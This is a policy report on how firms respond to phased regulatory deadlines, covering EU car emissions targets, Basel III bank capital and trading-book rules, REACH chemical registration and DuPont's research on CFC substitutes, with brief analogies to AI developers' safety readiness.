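European car makers faced a stepped schedule without such savings. EU law set a target for the average carbon dioxide emissions of each maker's new cars, with a fine of €95 per car sold for every gram per kilometre above it. A target of 130 grams applied in full from 2015, and a target of 95 grams followed in 2020. Each maker could leave out its highest-emitting 5% of new cars in 2020, but all new cars counted from 2021.

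According to European Environment Agency figures, the average new car emitted about 120 grams in 2015, already well below the target. Between the steps, the average fell slightly to 118 grams in 2016, then rose to about 122 grams in 2019. In 2020, the first year of the new target, it fell by roughly 12% to about 108 grams, and the share of electric and plug-in hybrid cars rose from about 3% to 11%.

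A carmaker that beat its target in 2019 could not carry the surplus forward, while an electric car sold in 2020 counted twice towards the new target under a temporary bonus for low-emission cars. Makers therefore had good reason to hold back electric models until 2020. Other factors also affected average emissions. Buyers had been moving from diesel to petrol and towards heavier cars, which raised the average before 2020, and Germany and France increased their subsidies for electric cars during that year.

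The later figures fit the pattern less well. On the newer test, which gives higher readings, the average fell from about 115 grams in 2021 to 108 in 2022, though no new target began that year. Makers had more electric models on sale by then, and waiting lists may have delayed some sales from 2021 to 2022. The average then stayed near 107 grams in 2023 and 2024. Most of the progress came around the start of a target, but a step can also set off changes that continue for another year or two.

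A phased standard does not always prevent such jumps. Until 2010, the American truck standard of 2007 required only half of new engines to meet the full nitrogen oxide limit. According to Freeman and colleagues, most makers used the averaging rules to build all their engines to an intermediate level, which let them delay adopting a more demanding technology until 2010. The soot limit applied in full from 2007, so buyers still faced a sudden change in equipment and price.

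### Averaging the 2025 target over three years

The EU's next target was 15% below the 2021 level, or about 94 grams, and applied from 2025. The average was still near 107 grams in 2024, so many carmakers expected fines. In March 2025 the Commission announced that they could meet the target on average over 2025 to 2027, and the Parliament and the member states approved the change in May.

The amendment works like the Acid Rain savings in reverse, because a carmaker can borrow from later years. Suppose a company sells one million cars a year, has a target of 94 grams, and averages 100 grams in 2025. Under the original rule, it would owe €570 million. Under the amendment, it would owe nothing if it averaged 95 grams in 2026 and 87 in 2027, since its three-year average would be 94. But a company that makes little progress in the first two years needs a very large improvement in the third. If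 several large carmakers reach 2027 in that position, the EU will face the same pressure to relax the rule as American regulators did in the 1970s.

Fully electric cars still rose from 13.6% of new EU registrations in 2024 to 17.4% in 2025, according to the European car makers' association. If all other new cars had stayed the same, this would have lowered average emissions by about 4%, a third of the reduction needed to reach the target. Growing sales of hybrids would have lowered emissions further.

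This is weak evidence that the extra time did no harm. Makers had already paid to develop cheaper electric models, such as the Renault 5 and the Citroën ë-C3, before the Commission announced the change, so they had a strong reason to sell them. Sales in 2025 therefore reflect investment made under the old schedule, and nobody knows how many more electric cars makers would have sold if they had still faced fines that year.

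Any effect on investment would appear first in plans for later models. Porsche postponed several electric models in September 2025, but it blamed weak demand for luxury electric cars, so the postponement is poor evidence of the amendment's effect. The amendment did hurt carmakers that were ahead of their targets. They can sell the benefit to a competitor by reporting their fleets together, but competitors with two more years to comply have less reason to pay. Volvo Cars, which had prepared for the 2025 target, had opposed weakening it.

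In December 2025 the Commission proposed similar averaging for 2030 to 2032 and a weaker target for 2035. By then, a car maker planning its 2030 models had seen the EU relax one target and propose relaxing two more within a year.

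## Why banks met Basel III early, and what later delays changed

European car makers made most of their progress close to the date of each new target. In 2010, regulators from the main financial centres agreed to raise banks' capital requirements in steps ending in 2019, and most large banks, unlike the car makers, reached the final level years early. Regulators then repeatedly postponed a later reform, which changes how banks measure the risks of their trading, and many banks slowed their preparations or dropped part of them. The two reforms cover many of the same banks, so comparing them helps to explain what makes firms prepare early.

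### What a capital ratio measures

A bank's capital is funding it doesn't have to repay, mostly money from shareholders and profits it has kept. Capital absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. For example, a small bank might have assets of 100.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 40 | 50% | 20 |
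| Business loans | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | 60 |

The bank paid for these assets with 97 of deposits and other debt, and 3 of capital. If borrowers fail to repay 2, the bank's capital drops to 1 and its depositors are still safe. If they fail to repay 4, the bank owes 1 more than its assets are worth.

Regulators divide a bank's capital by its weighted total, in which risky assets count for more than safe ones. The ratio here is 3/60, or 5%. To raise it to 7%, the bank needs capital of 4.2. It can get the missing 1.2 by selling new shares or by keeping profits it would have paid out as dividends. It can also leave its capital at 3 and cut its business loans by about 17, which lowers the weighted total to 43. Both options raise the ratio to 7%, but the second leaves businesses with less credit.

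The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, published Basel III in September 2010 in response to the financial crisis. The agreement relies mainly on common equity tier 1 (CET1), the capital that absorbs losses best. It sets a minimum CET1 ratio of 4.5% and adds a buffer of 2.5%, for a total of 7%. The world's most important banks must also meet a surcharge. The Committee phased in the minimum first and the buffer afterwards.

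| From 1 January | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum plus buffer | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 5.125% | 5.75% | 6.375% | 7.0% |

A bank that uses up part of its capital buffer can stay open but has to limit dividends and bonuses. Once the buffer applies in full, a bank with a capital ratio just below 7% must keep at least 40% of its profits, and a bank just above 4.5% must keep all of them. This penalty is small enough that regulators can impose it on one bank or on fifty. In 1973, by contrast, the EPA could punish Chrysler's weak efforts only with a finding that might have closed the company.

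### How fast the shortfalls closed

The Committee regularly calculates how much more capital large international banks would need if the final rules already applied. The table combines several rounds of these calculations. The capital target is 7% plus any surcharge.

| Date | Average CET1 ratio | Shortfall against the final target |
|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | 7.1% | €485.6 billion |
| December 2011 | | €384.1 billion |
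| June 2012 | 8.5% | €208.2 billion |
| December 2012 | | €115.0 billion |
| June 2013 | | €57.5 billion |
| June 2015 | 11.5% | None |

The first row comes from the Basel Committee's *Results of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 30 June 2011*, and the next two come from figures the Basel Committee (2013) released. The remaining rows come from London South East's *Basel III shows large banks have cut capital shortfall in half* and riskcompliance.biz's *All large internationally active banks meet Basel III minimum and CET1 target* (2016). The riskcompliance.biz article reproduces a later Committee announcement.

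The shortfall fell by 88% in two years. In June 2013, when only €57.5 billion remained, the schedule required a ratio of 3.5%, half the final level. The rating agency Fitch found that the world's most important banks had collectively met their requirements five years early, according to GlobalCapital's *Fitch sees banks hit Basel III ratios early*. A collective figure can hide one bank's shortfall behind another's surplus, but the Committee counted only the banks that fell short and still found no shortfall by June 2015, three and a half years before the final step.

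The task was also smaller than the one car makers faced in 1970. Banks did not have to invent anything, and large banks earned €379.6 billion after tax in the year to June 2012. The capital shortfall remaining at the end of that year was about 55% of those profits, though the profitable banks were not always the ones that needed capital.

Large European banks were early for Basel III partly because a European regulator had set them a much earlier deadline. In late 2011 the European Banking Authority told them to reach a capital ratio of 9%, on its own definition of capital, by the end of June 2012. The global shortfall fell by €175.9 billion in the six months before that date, the biggest drop between any two rounds in the table.

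American banks had no such target, but they also moved early. *The Evolution of US Bank Capital around the Implementation of Basel III* (Siedlarek, 2024) tracks bank holding companies with more than $1 billion in assets, using tier 1 capital, a slightly broader measure than CET1. Average ratios rose by up to 6 percentage points after the crisis and levelled off around 2012. American regulators published their proposal in June 2012 and the final rule in July 2013. The new minimums became binding for most banks in January 2015, two years after the international schedule began. The late start did little harm, because by then the average bank in every size group had been comfortably above the requirement for years.

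### Why most banks did not wait

One reason to start early is that building capital from profits takes time. Suppose the small bank starts 2013 with a ratio of 5% and earns 0.4 a year. The schedule doesn't require a higher ratio until 2016. If the bank keeps half its profits from the start and puts them into government bonds, its ratio rises by a third of a point each year and reaches 7% in January 2019, and shareholders still get a dividend every year. If it pays out all its profits until the end of 2015, it falls short as soon as the 2016 requirement takes effect. It then has to keep all its profits for three years or sell new shares to investors who know it needs the capital.

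This explains why banks started promptly, but disclosure may explain more of why they finished so early. Banks began to publish the ratio they would have if the final rules already applied, often called the "fully loaded" ratio. Suppose three banks have fully loaded ratios of 9%, 7% and 5%, and investors know the figures but not which bank has which. If no bank publishes, investors treat each as a 7% bank, so the strongest bank gains by publishing. Investors then expect the other two to average 6%, so the 7% bank also gains by publishing, and investors can infer that the last bank has 5%.

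The weakest bank now pays more to borrow starting that day rather than in 2019, even though the phase-in gives it six more years to satisfy its regulator. In the worked example, disclosure raises b, the private benefit of being ready. The argument depends on a figure that all banks calculate the same way and that outsiders can trust. If each bank could choose its own definition, the weakest would choose a flattering one and investors would learn little.

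The evidence that investors pushed banks in this way is indirect. The Basel Committee's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022) found that the banks most affected by the reforms also had the largest falls in their cost of capital. This suggests that investors noticed and rewarded the improvement, but it doesn't show that banks acted in order to earn that reward. Smaller American banks also built up ratios well above the new minimum, even though investors and analysts probably watch them much less closely than the largest banks.

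Supervisors also put pressure on banks through stress tests, which estimate how much capital a bank would have left after a severe recession. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made these tests compulsory for American banks with more than $50 billion in assets. From 2011 the Federal Reserve could also object to a large bank's planned dividends if the bank would end up with too little capital. Large banks therefore faced possible limits on dividends well before 2016, when the Basel buffer could first restrict them.

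Stress tests can explain some of the difference between large and small American banks, but not the general rise in their ratios. Siedlarek found that the largest banks raised their ratios earlier and by more than the others did. But banks with less than $50 billion in assets, which faced neither the compulsory tests nor the surcharge, also raised theirs substantially.

The crisis probably explains a good part of that. American banks' capital ratios began to rise in 2008 and 2009, before the Committee had published Basel III, when banks had just taken heavy losses and had strong reasons to rebuild. The weakest banks started last, and the ratio that 90% of banks exceeded kept falling throughout 2009, to less than 8%, before recovering to about 10% by 2012. Siedlarek thought that these banks might have found it harder to rebuild. Doubts about the rule would not explain their delay well, since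 such weak banks had urgent reasons to want capital anyway.

To separate the rule's effect from the crisis's, Siedlarek cites a 2022 working paper he wrote with Nicholas Fritsch. The new rules changed which kinds of capital counted, which lowered some banks' measured capital much more than others'. Fritsch and Siedlarek compared the more and less affected banks before and after the June 2012 proposal. Banks responded soon after it was published, two and a half years before the minimums became binding for most of them, and those that stood to lose more responded more strongly. The crisis had affected every bank and was several years old by 2012, so this pattern is the best evidence that announcing the rule caused some of the early action.

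### Capital that a bank can give back

Banks also risked little by moving early, because they can undo most of the decision. If regulators drop a capital rule, a bank can return the surplus to shareholders through dividends or buybacks. A car maker that has built a catalyst factory can't reverse its investment in a similar way.

Suppose the firm in the worked example could recover 9 of its 10 if the rule were dropped. It would then build early if it saw at least a 27% chance that the rule would apply, down from 79%. If investors also rewarded early readiness with savings worth 1, that threshold would drop to zero, and the firm would build even if it were sure that the rule would never apply. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why doubts about enforcement should delay building up capital, which is largely recoverable, much less than they delay spending on scrubbers, software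 or specialist staff.

### What the Committee's evaluation found

The 2022 evaluation covered many countries and most of the reforms that had taken effect by 2019. CET1 ratios rose more at banks that the new rules affected more heavily. The improvement came mostly from added capital, and much less from cutting loans or moving into safer assets. The Committee found "no robust evidence and only some indication" that banks with low initial ratios had lent less than others. A shorter schedule might have led more of them to shrink, because a bank can sell loans faster than it can build up capital from profits.

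The evaluation also found that banks with larger shortfalls improved more under two liquidity rules, which require banks to hold assets they can sell quickly and to rely less on short-term borrowing. This makes the Basel rules a somewhat more likely cause, because a test of capital gives a bank less reason to change its liquidity.

The Committee was evaluating its own reforms, however, and mostly used data up to 2019, when interest rates were low and economies broadly stable. Its methods controlled for general trends and several alternative explanations, but the crisis and the stress tests put the most pressure on weak banks, which also had to do the most under Basel III. The Committee may therefore have credited the rules with some improvement that had other causes. It also evaluated whether the reforms worked, so a bank that reached 7% in 2013 would count in their favour just as much as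 one that reached it in 2018.

### The final package and its moving dates

In December 2017 the Committee completed Basel III with a package that mainly limits the use of internal models. These are banks' own risk calculations, which regulators let some banks use instead of the standard weights. Under the new output floor, a bank's models can't reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard methods give. If the standard total for the small bank is 60, its models can't lower it below 43.5.

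The same reforms included new rules for the trading book, meaning the shares, bonds and derivatives that a bank buys and sells. The Committee adopted them in January 2016 and revised them in January 2019. Banks can calculate the capital they need for this trading with a standard formula or, with a supervisor's approval, an internal model that has passed several new tests.

| | Most of the 2017 package | Trading-book rules |
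|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | 2022, moved to 2023 | 2019, moved to 2022, then 2023 |
| European Union | 2025 | 2025, moved to 2026, then 2027 |
| United Kingdom | 2027 | 2027 for the standard formula, 2028 for internal models |
| United States | No date | No date |

The Committee moved the start to 2023 because of the pandemic. Later delays had more to do with what other countries were doing. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) explains why the EU postponed the trading rules. Canada and Japan had adopted them, but the United States had not said clearly when or how it would. Banks compete for trading business across borders, so the Commission feared that European banks would lose business to American ones if the EU applied the rules before the United States did. Much like the car makers of the 1970s, each government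 that waited gave the others a reason to wait too.

EU law allowed the Commission to postpone the trading rules by at most two years, and it did so in two one-year delays. In June 2026 it kept the 2027 date but adopted three years of relief, including a multiplier that cancels any increase in a bank's trading requirement. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* states that the relief would apply from 1 January 2027 unless the European Parliament or the Council objected. The legal limit on delays therefore kept the date in place but still let the Commission adopt relief from the full requirement. The EPA made a similar compromise in its 2026 truck proposal.

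Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reported on 1 December that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, expected a vote on the final American rules by the end of the year. But the March 2026 proposal had no starting date. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, warned that without one, risk teams would struggle to get the resources to begin work. It is much harder for a manager to justify spending on a compliance project that has no deadline.

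### Whether American banks held capital for a stricter rule

In July 2023, American regulators proposed a much stricter version of Basel III, which they estimated would raise CET1 requirements by 16% for the banks it affected. A revised plan in 2024 reduced the increase to 9% for the most important banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). A large bank that had to hold $100 billion in CET1 capital might have planned for about $116 billion in 2023 and $109 billion a year later. The March 2026 proposals rescinded the 2023 version, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026).

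If capital is as reversible as the theory assumes, banks should have built it up after the first proposal and paid some of it out when regulators backed away from it. JPMorgan Chase's reported CET1 ratio roughly followed this path, rising from just under 14% in mid-2023 to more than 15% at the end of 2024, then falling to slightly below 15% by autumn 2025.

But one bank's ratio is weak evidence. JPMorgan's was still rising after the softer plan came out in September 2024, and the bank was making record profits, which raise the ratio unless the bank pays them out. Stress tests also affect how much capital a bank wants to hold, and the Federal Reserve was changing those too. In September it completed changes that should make the resulting requirements less volatile (Federal Reserve, 2026). A convincing test would compare banks that faced a large increase in requirements under the 2023 proposal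 with banks that faced a small one, as Fritsch and Siedlarek did for 2012.

### How banks slowed their work on trading models

Internal trading models take years to build and must meet detailed rules, so they resemble what this report calls safety capacity more closely than capital does. The evidence, which comes from interviews, surveys and statements by supervisors, fairly consistently suggests that banks delayed work on these models when regulators postponed deadlines, but no one has measured the effect with a comparison group.

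IFLR's *Banks put FRTB on hold*, based mostly on anonymous interviews, reported that several European banks had stopped all work on the trading rules (the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, or FRTB) by late 2017, when the official start was still 2019. One bank's head of regulatory strategy said that testing was impossible because "no one knows the parameters". He expected a delay until 2022, if the rules survived at all. Some banks had started at full speed before the Committee published the standards but had since scaled back.

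These banks had reasons to wait besides the date. The Committee was still negotiating how to test the models, and an official European report had found that about 40% of trading desks would probably fail one of the tests. British banks also didn't know where they would be allowed to do business after Brexit. A bank that built a model in 2017 would have had to change it when the revised standard came out in 2019, so waiting made sense even for a bank certain that the rules would eventually apply.

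Seven years later, ISDA's *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book* (2024) found much the same behaviour. ISDA, the derivatives trade association, and the consultancy EY interviewed executives at 26 global banks. Several had started early and invested heavily in cleaner data and more exact calculations of possible losses. As the deadlines were postponed and came to differ between countries, these banks moved money and staff to other work and concentrated on the standard formula.

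Most of the banks that used internal models had intended in 2012 to keep using them to the same extent. By 2024 many planned to stop using them to calculate capital. Those that would keep them planned to cover only 15–40% of their trading books, compared with an average of 85% under the old rules. *Banks turn away from FRTB internal models in Europe*, a report by the trade publication Risk.net, found that banks there expected to apply for approval of fewer models than a 2019 survey by the European Central Bank had suggested. Risk.net's *Revealed* later named BNP Paribas, Deutsche Bank and Intesa Sanpaolo as the three EU banks that had applied.

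The delays were only one reason banks gave up their models. Almost every bank in the ISDA study complained that the model rules were too complex for the benefit they offered. The output floor also limits how much capital a good model can save, and the new standard formula is much better than the old one, so banks have less need for their own models. Many would probably have given them up even if regulators had kept the 2019 deadline. ISDA's members also wanted looser rules, which gave them a reason to stress how unattractive models had become.

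All the banks interviewed said they would continue to manage their trading risks whichever method they used for the regulator. They expected to keep using internal measures of possible losses, but put off the more demanding version that a supervisor would have tested and approved. Some worried about losing the specialists who build such models to other departments, technology firms or AI start-ups. If those people leave during a delay, the bank can't simply resume the work where it stopped.

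### Old models that nobody wanted to repair

The delays did further harm that the worked example doesn't cover. In that example, a firm without new safety capacity had none at all, but these banks were still using older models. Once a replacement seemed close, they had little reason to maintain the older models.

Suppose that fixing a fault in an old model costs 3 and is worth 1 for each year the model stays in use. A bank that expects to use the model for one more year won't fix the fault. If regulators postpone the replacement three times, by a year each time, the bank faces the same choice after each postponement and never makes the repair. It ends up using the faulty model for four years, so the repair would have been worth 4. If regulators had announced the full three-year delay at the start, the bank would have fixed the fault then.

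The Dutch banking association NVB (2025) told the Commission that neither banks nor the ECB wanted to spend time on changes to the old models "given their imminent demise". Known faults therefore went uncorrected. In January 2026 staff at the ECB, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, wrote that the upkeep and repair of current models had been "deprioritised". They warned that continued uncertainty could lead banks to delay investment in managing market risk. They objected in particular to deciding on delays year by year and preferred a fixed three-year framework.

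The ECB staff described market conditions in which poor models would be dangerous. In April 2025, while banks were still using the old models, a common index of expected share-price swings jumped by 30 points. The staff wrote that on such occasions the traditional assumptions behind market-risk models had failed to account for sudden changes. They did not estimate how many faults banks had left in place or how much risk this added.

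Outside data suppliers also held back. To use an internal model without a heavy extra charge, a bank needs evidence of enough real trades in each kind of asset, and few banks have this for everything they trade. The industry had expected data companies to pool trades from many banks and sell the results. According to the Commission, these services remained limited because few banks had adopted models and large countries were late with the rules. ISDA's interviewees also noticed that the services had not appeared as expected. The shortage makes models more expensive to use, so banks have another reason to avoid them and ask for relief. The Commission was justifying its own relief measures, but its explanation is plausible. California's delays in the 1960s seem to have similarly discouraged independent makers of emission devices.

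### What banks built because they had to report it

Banks did get ready for the standard formula. The EU first required them to calculate the formula's result and report it to supervisors. Only later would the result determine how much capital they needed. The reporting continued through both postponements. In April 2025, the trade association NVB wrote that all European banks were "without exception" ready to use the formula from 2026. A trade association can't really vouch for every bank in Europe, but the claim fits with supervisors having received the figures for several years.

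Supervisors also learned from the reports what the full rules would do. Using data from mid-2025 and estimates for planned internal models, the ECB calculated that the rules would lower the CET1 ratio of five large banks by more than half a percentage point, raise it by as much at five others, and make little difference to most. When banks asked for relief, the authorities could therefore check how much each one would lose. Ruckelshaus had to get such information about car makers through hearings and subpoenas.

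Banks did not have to make similar reports on their progress with the new internal models, and this was the work they cut back. Reporting may help explain the difference, but the formula was also simpler, and every bank would need it, while the models were optional.

Because banks reported under the new rules long before those rules were binding, they had to run the old and new systems side by side, which turned some of them against further delay. DerivSource reports that 21 of 32 global banks polled by two trade groups in 2025 wanted another year's delay. But AFME (2025), the association of Europe's wholesale banks, reported that a significant minority of its members wanted to start in 2026 with some relief, partly to end the double work. ECB staff had also argued, in a published response from May 2025, that a delay would "unfairly penalise" banks that were ready. The Commission postponed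 the rules anyway. In December, NVB's *Do not delay the go-live of FRTB any further* (2025) likewise opposed delaying the 2027 start.

### Why outsiders could see capital but not models

Anyone can look up and compare banks' capital ratios, but the state of a trading model is much harder to judge. A bank may know that its model has a fault and that some of the people who understood it have left, but an investor reading its annual report usually can't tell. Investors therefore don't penalize a bank for letting its models decline until it makes an unexpected loss, and they give little credit to a bank that improves them. Capital was also easier for researchers to track. The Committee could measure the capital shortfall to the nearest €100 million, while ISDA had to ask executives how their model projects were going.

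The two reforms differed in more than disclosure. Banks knew the final capital level from 2010, and the dates for the main capital steps mostly held. The rules for trading models kept changing, and their dates were moved. Banks could also give surplus capital back, but they could not recover money spent on a model that no longer met the rules. These differences all favoured early action on capital and delay on models, so the comparison can't show how much disclosure contributed by itself.

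An AI developer's ability to monitor and test its systems is more like the trading models, because it depends on staff and tools that outsiders rarely see. A published measure of readiness would help only if firms could not easily manipulate it. Even the capital ratio is open to manipulation, because some banks calculate part of their risk-weighted assets with their own models, and a model that understates risk makes the published ratio look better.

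## Chemical registration and phase-out dates

REACH, the European Union's main law on chemicals, entered into force in June 2007. It required chemical companies to file evidence about the hazards of their products by dates fixed years in advance. Officials could count the files on the day they were due, but needed years to assess their quality. REACH also sets dates after which companies must stop using some of the most dangerous substances unless they get permission. In the international phase-out of CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, governments brought the dates forward, unlike in all the earlier cases.

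### Three registration dates that held

Under REACH, a company must register a chemical before selling a tonne or more of it a year in the EU. The registration file, or dossier, must describe the chemical's properties and how to use it safely. Companies with the largest volumes had to register first. Viñas, of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), gave rounded figures for the first two deadlines, and *Registration post 2018* (Braunschweiler, 2018) gave the count for the third.

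| Deadline | Yearly volume per company | Dossiers | Substances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2010 | 1,000 tonnes or more | About 20,000 | About 3,400 |
| 31 May 2013 | 100 to 1,000 tonnes | About 9,000 | About 3,000 |
| 31 May 2018 | 1 to 100 tonnes | 33,363 | 11,114 |

Some especially hazardous substances had the 2010 deadline at lower volumes. Source: Viñas; Braunschweiler.

All three dates held, and by the summer of 2018 ECHA had received 88,319 registrations for 21,551 substances. About 26,000 of these fall outside the three deadline counts, presumably because companies also register when they start selling a chemical between deadlines. According to ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as Reach passes final* (2018), the total was close to the forecast of 90,000 registrations, but ECHA had expected 30,000 substances. Some companies may have stopped selling a chemical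 to avoid the cost of registering it, much as some owners closed their coal plants. The substance forecast may also have been too high, since Braunschweiler noted that the number of substances was similar to that on the US market.

ECHA offered a narrow extension to companies in exceptional circumstances. *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018) lists 672 applications, 638 of them from companies whose test data would not be ready in time. ECHA accepted 576, less than 2% of the dossiers. These companies still had to file by the deadline and got extra time only for the missing information. In 1973, by contrast, unready car makers won a later date for the whole industry. With 5,435 companies filing in 2018, hardly any chemical company could move the deadline by being unready, and an extension for one company did not give its competitors more time.

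### Filed on time, with gaps

By the end of August 2018, ECHA had rejected only about 1% of the 2018 dossiers at its first check. But that check establishes whether all the required information is present, so the low rejection rate is weak evidence of the information's quality.

For *REACH Compliance* (Springer, Herrmann and colleagues, 2015), two German authorities screened dossiers from the 2010 deadline for chemicals with volumes of at least 1,000 tonnes a year. They checked whether each dossier met the legal requirements on eight points, such as genetic damage, effects on reproduction and how quickly the chemical breaks down in the environment. Of the 1,814 dossiers they could assess, 58% failed on at least one point, 42% remained unresolved and only one passed on all eight.

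That result sounds worse than it is, because a dossier failed if it fell short on a single point. A company with an independent 45% chance of passing on each point would pass on all eight about once in 600 times. Most of the failed dossiers fell short on only one or two points. Common faults were tests on a material that did not match the registered chemical and studies that did not follow the official guidelines. The unresolved dossiers mostly used data from a similar chemical or argued that a test was unnecessary. REACH allows both if the company can justify them, so some of these companies may have known enough about their chemicals.

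The German authorities later examined such arguments in more detail and scored each point separately. *REACH Compliance* (2020), from the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt), reports that on average 45% of the entries met the requirements, 24% did not, and 31% remained unresolved. By these criteria, the failure rate was between 24% and 55%. According to BfR, the German risk assessment institute, the project covered more than 3,800 dossiers for volumes of at least 100 tonnes. It left out smaller volumes, so we can't tell whether companies that had until 2018 filed better dossiers.

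ECHA's own checks found more faults. In 2018, ECHA checked 286 registrations and asked for more information on 211, or 74%, according to CIRS's *ECHA Asks Registrants to Improve REACH Data Compliance*. *Report REACH Evaluation* gives a similar failure rate of 70% for more than 2,000 dossiers. ECHA concentrated on chemicals of potential concern in 2018, so the 74% rate is probably higher than the rate across all dossiers.

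Some gaps were also lawful, because a company must propose certain long and expensive tests to ECHA and wait for a decision before running them. This rule is partly meant to avoid needless animal experiments. According to ECHA, companies made 770 such proposals for the 2013 deadline, 563 of them for tests on animals. These companies met the deadline with some of the work still to do, and ECHA knew which tests remained.

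A company that unlawfully left data out of its registration dossier risked little. According to Assent's *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data*, ECHA had to check only 5% of dossiers, and a failed check usually led to a request for the missing data. Suppose a test costs €100,000 and ECHA would ask for it five years after the deadline. At the 10% discount rate used in the worked example, the delayed test costs about €62,000 in today's money. With a 5% chance of a check, leaving the test out costs the company about €3,100 on average. ECHA later planned to check about 30% of registered substances by 2027, but at a 30% chance the average cost is still only €18,600. Even a company certain to be checked saves €38,000 by waiting, unless ECHA adds a penalty or customers care about the result.

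Companies therefore had much more reason to expect officials to enforce the filing deadline than to expect them to check the quality of the filings soon. A company that did not file could not legally sell its chemical. AI developers face a similar temptation to publish poor safety frameworks on time, since officials can see whether a framework exists more quickly than they can judge its quality.

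Companies assembled so much information under REACH that ECHA's registration director called it the largest database of chemical properties in the world, ICIS reported. Nobody measured how much of it companies already knew before the law, so the number of dossiers doesn't show how much new knowledge the deadlines produced. Viñas expected companies in the 2018 group to need more new tests, because less information existed on chemicals sold in small volumes. The deadlines probably worked better at making companies collect and share the information they already had than at making them pay for the most expensive new tests.

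### When companies started looking for substitutes

REACH treats the most dangerous chemicals more strictly. ECHA first adds a substance to a Candidate List, for example because it causes cancer. The Commission may later move it to the Authorisation List and set two dates. After the sunset date, nobody may sell or use the substance without an authorisation, apart from exempt uses. The latest application date comes at least 18 months earlier. A company that applies by then may keep selling or using the substance after the sunset date until the Commission decides on its application.

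A company can therefore get extra time only by doing some of the work, including an analysis of the alternatives. ECHA's *Causal impacts of the REACH Authorisation process on the use of substances* (2021) puts the average cost of an application at €200,000 for each use. ECHA had received no applications for almost half of the listed substances, which suggests that many users had found alternatives or stopped using the substances.

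ECHA's *Impacts of REACH restriction and authorisation on substitution in the EU* (2020) reports a 2019 survey that asked companies when they had started to replace substances covered by these rules. The survey went to 554 companies and trade associations, and 96 companies answered. Thirty-six said that authorisation had largely prompted them to replace substances. The 36 could name more than one starting point and gave 48 answers.

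| Stage at which work on a substitute began | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Officials screen the substance and analyse the options | 10% |
| ECHA adds it to the Candidate List | 25% |
| ECHA recommends it for the Authorisation List | 21% |
| The Commission adds it to the Authorisation List | 27% |
| Companies apply for authorisation | 17% |

Source: ECHA.

More than half of the answers named a stage before the sunset date became law. For restrictions, which ban or limit a substance directly, 70 percent of answers named a stage before the Commission's decision, and a third named the first public notice that officials intended to propose a restriction. Many companies evidently responded before they knew whether the rule would be adopted. Researching a substitute is, after all, a smaller commitment than building a new production line. Companies cited customer demand and their own sustainability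 policies as motives nearly as often as the authorisation process, though almost none expected a direct financial gain.

Firms that started replacing a chemical early did not necessarily finish early. The survey received 32 answers about chromium trioxide, a plating chemical whose sunset date had recently passed. Five respondents said they had replaced it, eleven said they were replacing it, ten said they planned to and six said they did not intend to. For substances whose sunset dates had passed more than three years earlier, over 70% of respondents already used an alternative.

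The survey probably missed many of the companies that replaced substances fastest. ECHA mostly contacted companies that had applied for authorisation or used a substance under someone else's application, and companies that had already replaced the substance had no need to apply. The survey also relied on companies' memories of when they began, and companies have some reason to tell their regulator that they acted promptly.

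Figures on actual use are better evidence. In its 2021 study, ECHA analysed the use of 97 hazardous substances in Sweden from 1992 to 2016, 36 of which had moved to the Authorisation List. It compared these with the rest, weighted so that their past volumes tracked those of the listed substances. Five years after listing, Swedish companies were using about 40% less per year than ECHA estimated they would have without it. The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval from 3% to 64%, and Swedish consumers may have bought more imported goods made with the same substances.

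ECHA also found that reported wastewater releases of the solvent 1,2-dichloroethane fell by about 66% compared with similar pollutants after the solvent was proposed for and added to the Candidate List. Its releases began to diverge from those of the other pollutants in the year before the listing, so companies may have anticipated the listing, or something else may have started the fall. Results for two other groups of chemicals were too unreliable to interpret.

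Bans sometimes had little effect even after they came into force. The EU restricted mercury in measuring devices from 2014, but 88.5% of the 392 devices that inspectors checked broke the rules. The inspectors may have picked suspicious products, but sellers were clearly still offering some illegal devices long after the deadline.

### DuPont's research on CFC substitutes

Manufacturers used CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and cleaning solvents. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorine from these gases would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The American company DuPont then had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how DuPont's policy changed over the next two decades.

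| Period | Prospect of regulation | DuPont's work on substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s to 1980 | US phases out most CFC sprays; EPA proposes wider limits | Research programme; findings published in 1980 |
| Early 1980s | EPA proposal stalls | Funding withdrawn |
| 1986–1987 | Treaty talks; new threat of US rules | Earlier work reviewed; company moves towards substitutes |
| 1988–1994 | Treaty tightened twice | 20 patents filed by end of 1989; first products in 1991; eight blends by end of 1994 |

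Sources: Maxwell and Briscoe; DuPont; ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*.

In the 1970s DuPont and other chemical companies also contributed $3–5 million to a programme of atmospheric research to test the ozone theory, which was separate from DuPont's spending on substitutes. While that research went on, DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years, and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

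Manufacturers stopped looking for substitutes soon after regulation became less likely. In 1980 the EPA proposed limits on uses other than sprays, but industry opposed them, and the Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, had little interest in new rules. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) dates the end of manufacturers' research to around 1981, based on a detailed history by Edward Parson. *Du Pont*, a critical account from Greenpeace, also places DuPont's decision after Reagan took office.

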